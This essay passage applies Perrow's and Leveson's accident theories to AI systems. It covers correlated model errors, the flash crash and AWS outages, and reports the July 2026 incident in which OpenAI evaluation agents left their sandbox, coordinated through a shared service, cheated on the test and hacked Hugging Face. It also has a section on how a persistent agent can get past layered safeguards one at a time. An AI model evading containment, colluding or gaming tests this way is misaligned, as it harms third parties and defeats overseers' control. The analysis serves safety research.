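Checking helps less when the checker makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss it 10 percent of the time, and the second reviewer adds nothing. This is a common-mode failure. For cases in between, with a correlation ρ between the reviewers' misses and a miss rate *p*, the chance that both miss is

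*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

One of Barrak's results is close to the worst case. With GPT-4o in all three roles, 28.6 percent of the final answers on the logic test were wrong, the same rate as for GPT-4o's first proposals. A chain of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini reduced this to 19.4 percent, but the mix of models may not explain the improvement, because Gemini alone got under 16 percent wrong. On the exam questions, three copies of GPT-4o did reduce the error rate, from about 40 to 23 percent, so a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes.

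*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions. By the formula above, two reviewers with that correlation would both miss about 7 percent of errors, which is closer to 10 percent than to 1. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and at this correlation even a thousand would be worth less than 1.5.

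Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce agreement 33 percent of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but these figures are inflated because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters always answered "50 percent", their errors would have a correlation of 1.

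### The flash crash of 2010

Automated trading is an older example of automated decisions affecting one another faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators traced the fall to an investment fund's program for selling E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

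High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs traded about 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves within seconds. The fund's program used volume as a sign of demand, much as the operators at Three Mile Island used the pressurizer level as a sign of how much water was in the core. Volume rose while demand was running out, just as the pressurizer level rose while the core was losing water.

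At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

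The flash crash supports Perrow's theory in one respect. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. Instead, ordinary behaviors combined in an unusual way. The crash also did not require opaque software, since the fund's program followed a rule that fits in one sentence. On the other hand, the program was poorly designed because it would sell at any price, and someone could have given it a limit.

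The pause is also good evidence for the value of slack. Nobody could have worked out the cause in five seconds, but the market recovered because buyers had time to return.

### A cloud outage and a forecast

A pause would not have helped in the October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a database that many other AWS services rely on and that programs find through DNS, the system that matches names to internet addresses. One program regularly drew up new lists of addresses, and three identical programs, called enactors, installed them. AWS used three so that the work would continue if one failed.

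On the night of 19 October, one enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, a second enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow enactor then replaced the new list with its old one, and the second enactor deleted that old list, leaving the database with no address. None of the enactors could repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

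Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the recovery set off further failures. The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to re-register so many of them at once that registrations expired before it finished, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks tested new machines before their network connections were ready and removed healthy equipment from service, until engineers turned off part of the safeguard. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

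Even the AWS website for reporting problems failed in a way Perrow would have recognized. AWS had designed it to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system kept responding with invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers.

The AWS outage fits the theory better than most of the famous disasters, because redundancy and safety checks combined to cause it and people could not repair it quickly. AWS describes ordinary automation and does not mention AI. The first fault was also a timing error of a kind familiar to programmers, so better testing might have caught it. The coupling was not tight everywhere, since servers that were already running kept working and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies.

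AI reportedly did play a part in a smaller AWS incident that December. According to a newspaper report cited in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, engineers let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. A tool that shows customers their costs was down for 13 hours. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI". On either account this looks like a component failure, since a single agent took a destructive action that its permissions allowed.

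Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, responds in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) to a proposal that AI agents should handle outages first and call a person only when they are stuck. He thinks the agents will often succeed, but that one day they will meet a fault too complex for them and make it worse by trying to repair it. The engineers who arrive late will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein finds support in the recent OpenAI incident, in which agents behaved in ways no colleague would have.

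His forecast has no date or probability, and agents that resolve most outages quickly could still reduce the total harm. The sequence is plausible, however, because part of it happened without AI in October 2025, when engineers had to switch off a safeguard that was removing healthy equipment. The examples for power grids are so far mainly hypothetical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents in an automated grid might follow one another and destabilize energy prices, but it does not report an actual case.

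### Remedies

AI is easier to rearrange than a nuclear plant, as Maas pointed out in 2018. Developers can reduce coupling by limiting an agent's speed and permissions, or by saving a state to return to. After its October outage, AWS disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and planned to limit how much equipment its health checks could remove at a time.

Maas and Reid et al. both recommend using varied models so that one blind spot does not affect every part of a system. But the evidence on shared errors suggests that buying models from different companies will help less than one might hope. A check that doesn't rely on a language model, such as running the code or comparing a booking with the traveler's calendar, is more independent.

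Maas also proposed sharing incident reports, but warned that companies may fear revealing how their systems work. *Incident 1442* in the public AI Incident Database records the December case at AWS, but it has to rely on press reports and Amazon's denial. AWS promises to publish accounts only of outages with broad and significant effects. Smaller failures are more common and could provide earlier warnings, so with such a threshold other companies miss much of what they could learn from.

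The remaining remedy is to have a person confirm the AI's actions before it takes them. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for a language model that operates a self-driving car, and say the screen would loosen the coupling. This works if the car is parked, but in traffic the car cannot wait for an answer before braking.

Even where there is time, people often approve without checking. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from medicine, defense and other fields in which people rubber-stamp fluent and confident recommendations, or stop noticing warnings because there are too many. Detailed explanations can make this worse by giving tired reviewers more to read. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can produce more decisions than their supervisors can examine. For example, reviewing 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes more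 than eight hours, while the agents may have performed them in a few minutes.

Maas adds that a person who approves everything may serve mainly to take the blame after an accident. Confirmation is more likely to work if agents ask for it only before the few irreversible actions. A request to delete a live system, for instance, should be rare enough for someone to stop and think.

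## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

### Opacity is not interaction

Interactive complexity concerns how separate parts of a system affect one another when some of them fail. A language model's parameter count shows how big the model is, but it doesn't show how interactively complex the system around it is. The billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) don't fail one by one, and nobody installs or repairs them separately. Their number also stays the same whatever people connect the model to. Writers who apply Perrow to AI often start from the size and opacity of the models, and they move too quickly from that kind of complexity to the interactive kind. Williams and Yampolskiy, for example, hold that more complex AI components make a system harder to comprehend and so lead to more normal accidents.

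Perrow distinguished sophistication from complexity. *Accidents, Normal* describes the jet engine as less complex, in his sense, than the piston engine. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), object that his list of traits still mixes properties that engineers distinguish, such as structural complexity and interactive complexity. A large model certainly has structural complexity.

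Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that treating a large model as one component only seems to reduce the number of interactions, because the model contains a vast array of components, inputs and human decisions. They may well be right. A model that translates, writes code and searches the web does the work of several older programs, and the procedures it has learned could interfere with one another. But to call an accident a normal accident on these grounds, an investigator would have to identify the procedures and show how they combined. Otherwise, the failure of one part would explain a strange output just as well.

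Opacity does count for something on Perrow's list, where it fits two of the eight traits of complex systems, indirect information and limited understanding.

### Harms without a surprise

Many harms that critics attribute to AI involve no unexpected interaction. If a program mistranslates a word and someone acts on the translation, one part has failed and the result was foreseeable. A program that wrongly refuses someone a benefit may not have malfunctioned, since officials may have chosen the criteria it applied.

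*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. The algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income, and Dobbe argues that the system lacked basic safeguards, including a proper way for families to contest its results. Kroll and colleagues describe an American program that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less spent on them for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not foresee that using cost to estimate illness would cause it.

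Some slow harms do involve feedback loops, which are a trait of complex systems. Dobbe gives the example of crime-prediction software that sends police to neighborhoods they already patrol heavily. They make more arrests there, and the arrests become data for the next version. People have time to interrupt this loop between versions, so the coupling is loose.

None of this makes the harms less serious, but the classification affects the remedy. Perrow thought that people could prevent component failures, so anyone who calls the Dutch scandal a normal accident excuses officials who could have avoided it. Writers on AI do not always follow Perrow's classification. Bianchi and colleagues overlook his denial that Chernobyl was a normal accident, whereas *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) correctly reports that he blamed Chernobyl, Bhopal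 and Challenger on serious managerial failures.

### Software can be stopped

The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within seconds, but the heat left in the core still damaged it. A program does nothing more once someone halts it. Engineers can then restore an earlier version, patch it and try again, which is impossible with a melted core. This is a large advantage, and Perrow's theory gives AI developers no reason to think they can't use it.

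The advantage has limits. Somebody has to know that there is a reason to stop the system, and restoring a program doesn't unsend its messages or make a stolen password secret again. Critch and Krueger add that shutting down many AI systems together may be dangerous even if each can stop safely alone. A hospital can manage when one doctor takes a sick day, but not when all of them do. A partial shutdown can be even worse. For example, a pilot can normally take off safely, but not if the air traffic controllers have stopped work. Critch and Krueger also ask what shutting down a system would mean if it could first send a copy of itself elsewhere.

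### Parts that look for a way through

The most important difference concerns chance. Perrow's accidents need several failures to coincide, and engineers add safeguards because such coincidences are rare. Suppose three safeguards each let through 1 percent of forbidden actions. If their lapses are independent and an action has to get past all three at once, the chance is

0.01³ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But an AI agent that meets an obstacle may search for a way around it. If it can work on one safeguard at a time, and keep what it has gained while it works on the next, it needs on average 100 attempts for each, or 300 altogether. The safeguards need not share a blind spot for this to happen. They can be entirely different, and they still fail together because the same agent is working on all of them.

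Searching has a cost, though, because failed attempts leave traces. If every attempt also has a 2 percent chance of alerting someone who stops the agent, it gets past all three safeguards only about 4 percent of the time. A fourth safeguard with no alarm would merely add another hundred attempts. (All these numbers are illustrative, and a safeguard that never lets anything through would defeat any amount of persistence.)

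An AI agent can do damage even if no part of it malfunctions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains when pursuing an imperfect measure of success is harmless and when it isn't. Suppose *H* is the true value of a behavior and *S* is the score that developers give it. If *S* and *H* differ by at most ε for every behavior available to the agent, then the behavior with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. In the worst case, the score is ε too high for the chosen behavior and ε too low for the best one. But developers generally know the error only for behavior they have tested. An agent that searches hard for a high score may find behavior for which the score is badly wrong, and in that case a more capable agent does more damage.

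Perrow's theory already included some purposeful parts, because he counted operators as parts of a system, and operators, like AI agents, work around rules. But Hochstein explains that people know roughly what to expect from their colleagues, and would consider one unreasonable for breaking through the company's security to finish a task, while they have no such expectations of AI agents.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that models do not pursue goals the way people do. It says that a model continues a story begun by its instructions and cannot step back to check whether the plan has become absurd. This may be right, but the arithmetic above holds for any agent that keeps trying, and an agent that can't question its plan is likely to try for longer.

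### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured whether models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work offline and separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages through a shared internal service, and they went looking for the answers to the test.

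The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read that the test also checked how an answer was found, although OpenAI's version had no such check.

OpenAI had warnings. One of its teams saw agents using the messages and the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

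Several parts of this fit Perrow well. Many things went wrong together, and some were connected in unexpected ways. Test runs that were supposed to be separate affected one another through a service they all used, which is the kind of hidden link he described on the oil tanker. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating carried over from other training, in which it had allowed them to cooperate. One agent doubted that attacking a real company was permitted but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, while others refused to take part.

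The people in charge also lacked a view of the whole, since those who handled the July outage did not know what the messages meant. However, The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that the test's designers at Berkeley had expected models to cheat by taking shortcuts and had built in a way to catch them.

Tight coupling is harder to find. The agent's 17,600 actions at Hugging Face took four and a half days, and almost ten weeks separated the first message between agents from the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes the view that organizations no longer have time to respond before the damage is done, but WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, reports that a presentation by OpenAI's own team dispelled the idea of a lightning attack. Individual steps were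 quick, but OpenAI could have paused the evaluation on any day in June with little disruption, a choice that the operators at Three Mile Island never had. In an update of 28 July to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) says it had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. So the software could be stopped, though this did not undo the intrusion.

The damage was also far from what Perrow meant by a catastrophe. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which is a claim about what more capable agents might do.

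The incident most clearly fails the criterion that no one made a serious avoidable mistake. In the purest kind of system accident, according to *Accidents, Normal*, "no one did anything seriously wrong". OpenAI writes that this incident "should never have occurred". Monitors that read models' written reasoning already covered much of the company's other work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around its public product can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

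Reducing the safeguards that make a model refuse was a sensible way to measure its abilities. Measuring them did not require leaving the monitors off. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, but *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* cites a TechCrunch report that the company had failed to configure it properly.

Hugging Face made mistakes too. Its tools detected the attack but did not alert a person in time, and one stolen credential gave access to several systems. Kyle Ryan of the security company Pensar, quoted by The Next Web, called the episode "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". OpenAI only had to switch on monitoring that it already used elsewhere, not pick one warning out of thousands. Perrow would point out that mistakes look obvious afterwards, but that is a weak excuse for an omission this simple.

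The incident therefore looks like a preventable accident in a complex but loosely coupled system. But the term "component failure" doesn't describe how it happened. Most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed, and it got in because it kept going until some of them worked. A repaired valve at Three Mile Island would have stayed repaired, but when OpenAI repaired the shared service, the agents found another way within days.

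### The Morris worm

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more optimistic. It compares the incident to the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer to measure the size of the network. Because of a bug, it overwhelmed the machines it reached, and within hours it had disabled about 6,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the internet. A loose group of researchers, many of whom didn't know each other, stopped it. The worm led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which became a model for other such teams.

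The commentary argues that accidents of this sort are inevitable and that society should treat the ones investigators can understand "as a gift". Malicious attackers will not publish their methods, so it is better to learn from a domestic accident first. The commentary also criticizes Perrow for not considering that society might find an accident cheaper than a redesign.

This is unfair to Perrow, who weighed these drawbacks and wanted to abandon or restrict only systems whose accidents could be too large to learn from. The Morris worm is also an odd example of a normal accident, because a Cornell commission found that Morris had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

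The commentary is right that accidents can be instructive, but the history it recounts shows how slowly people learn from them. The response team began with four part-time workers, and the international network that grew from it took more than 15 years to build. OpenAI drew too narrow a lesson from a small accident in early July, when the service crashed. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, not weeks later at a conference, as the commentary says. A delay of weeks would have strengthened the commentary's case for better channels between companies.

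If ordinary precautions would have prevented the incident, the obvious response is to require them. Gary Marcus's position in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* goes further and is closer to Perrow's. He wants the industry to slow down or pause because nobody can guarantee to prevent such incidents or say how serious they might become. He thinks companies will do so only if they are liable for the harm. OpenAI did some of what Perrow would have advised. It paused some training and isolated its test environments from one another. It also deliberately created slack by telling staff to stop an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

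### Accidents in which nothing fails

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson offers a different theory. In remarks reported by the trade magazine Control, she says that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of problems in the design and in how the parts interact. She treats safety as a problem of control. Designers first decide which states a system must never enter, then turn these into constraints, and then make sure that something enforces each one, such as a physical barrier, a program, a manager or a regulator. In her theory, an accident happens when a constraint is missing or isn't enforced.

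Dobbe lists four things that a controller needs. They can be applied to OpenAI's staff in the weeks before the attack:

| Condition | What it requires | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A constraint to enforce | Agents must stay offline and work separately |
| Action | A way to change what happens | Staff could stop the tests, but the rules on who should do so were unclear |
| Observation | Information about the system's state | The monitors were not running on these tests |
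| Model | A correct idea of how the system works | Those handling the July outage did not grasp that the agents were cooperating |

The table explains the incident without requiring us to decide whether anything "failed". The analysis is the same whether an agent crossed the boundary by accident or on purpose, which is a considerable advantage over Perrow's theory when the parts of a system pursue goals. The approach also covers slow harms like the Dutch scandal, which Perrow's theory does little to explain.

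Several people writing about AI in 2026 prefer Leveson for these reasons, including some who disagree about what the danger is. Kroll and colleagues want attention on the organizations that use AI, and they reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself. They argue that a model's benchmark scores describe only one component, so they cannot show that the whole system is safe. They add that closer study of disasters shows people knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act, contrary to the common belief that disasters are freak accidents. An essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the same theory to the opposite worry, that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. Its author used this kind of analysis at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024.

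In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, arguing that organizations can comply fully with every safety process and still drift into disaster.

Leveson's theory shares a weakness with Perrow's. After any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented it, so explaining past accidents is a weak test of the theory. To test it properly, analysts have to use it to find the constraint beforehand. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that AI makes this harder because a capable agent can act on its controllers. It might tamper with the logs they rely on, or influence the people who write the rules. A safety analysis then has to include computer security methods, which assume an opponent.

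### What Perrow still adds

Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow's chart. They note that aircraft and nuclear weapons are in its dangerous corner despite very good safety records, while mining is elsewhere and kills many people. This objection is partly mistaken, because Perrow was predicting only system accidents. Their argument that he should have classified designs instead of industries is stronger. Spacecraft, for example, are in his tightly coupled group, but their designers deliberately keep the coupling loose. They also quote Perrow's admission in his book that he may have based some positions on the chart on how often each system had accidents. Calling an AI system complex and tightly coupled because it has just had an accident would be circular in the same way.

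Still, the same critics call Perrow's identification of complexity and coupling "substantial and important", and agree that designers cannot fully plan for the interactions in a very complex system. This applies to Leveson's method too, because its constraints come from people who imagine what could go wrong, and Perrow explains why they cannot foresee everything. For example, before July 2026, few people would have written a rule against agents in separate tests encouraging one another to attack a third company.

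Perrow also asks whether to run a system at all and who bears the risk if it goes wrong, which a method for building safer systems does not address. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. In Perrow's terms it was a bystander, and he gave the safety of bystanders special weight.
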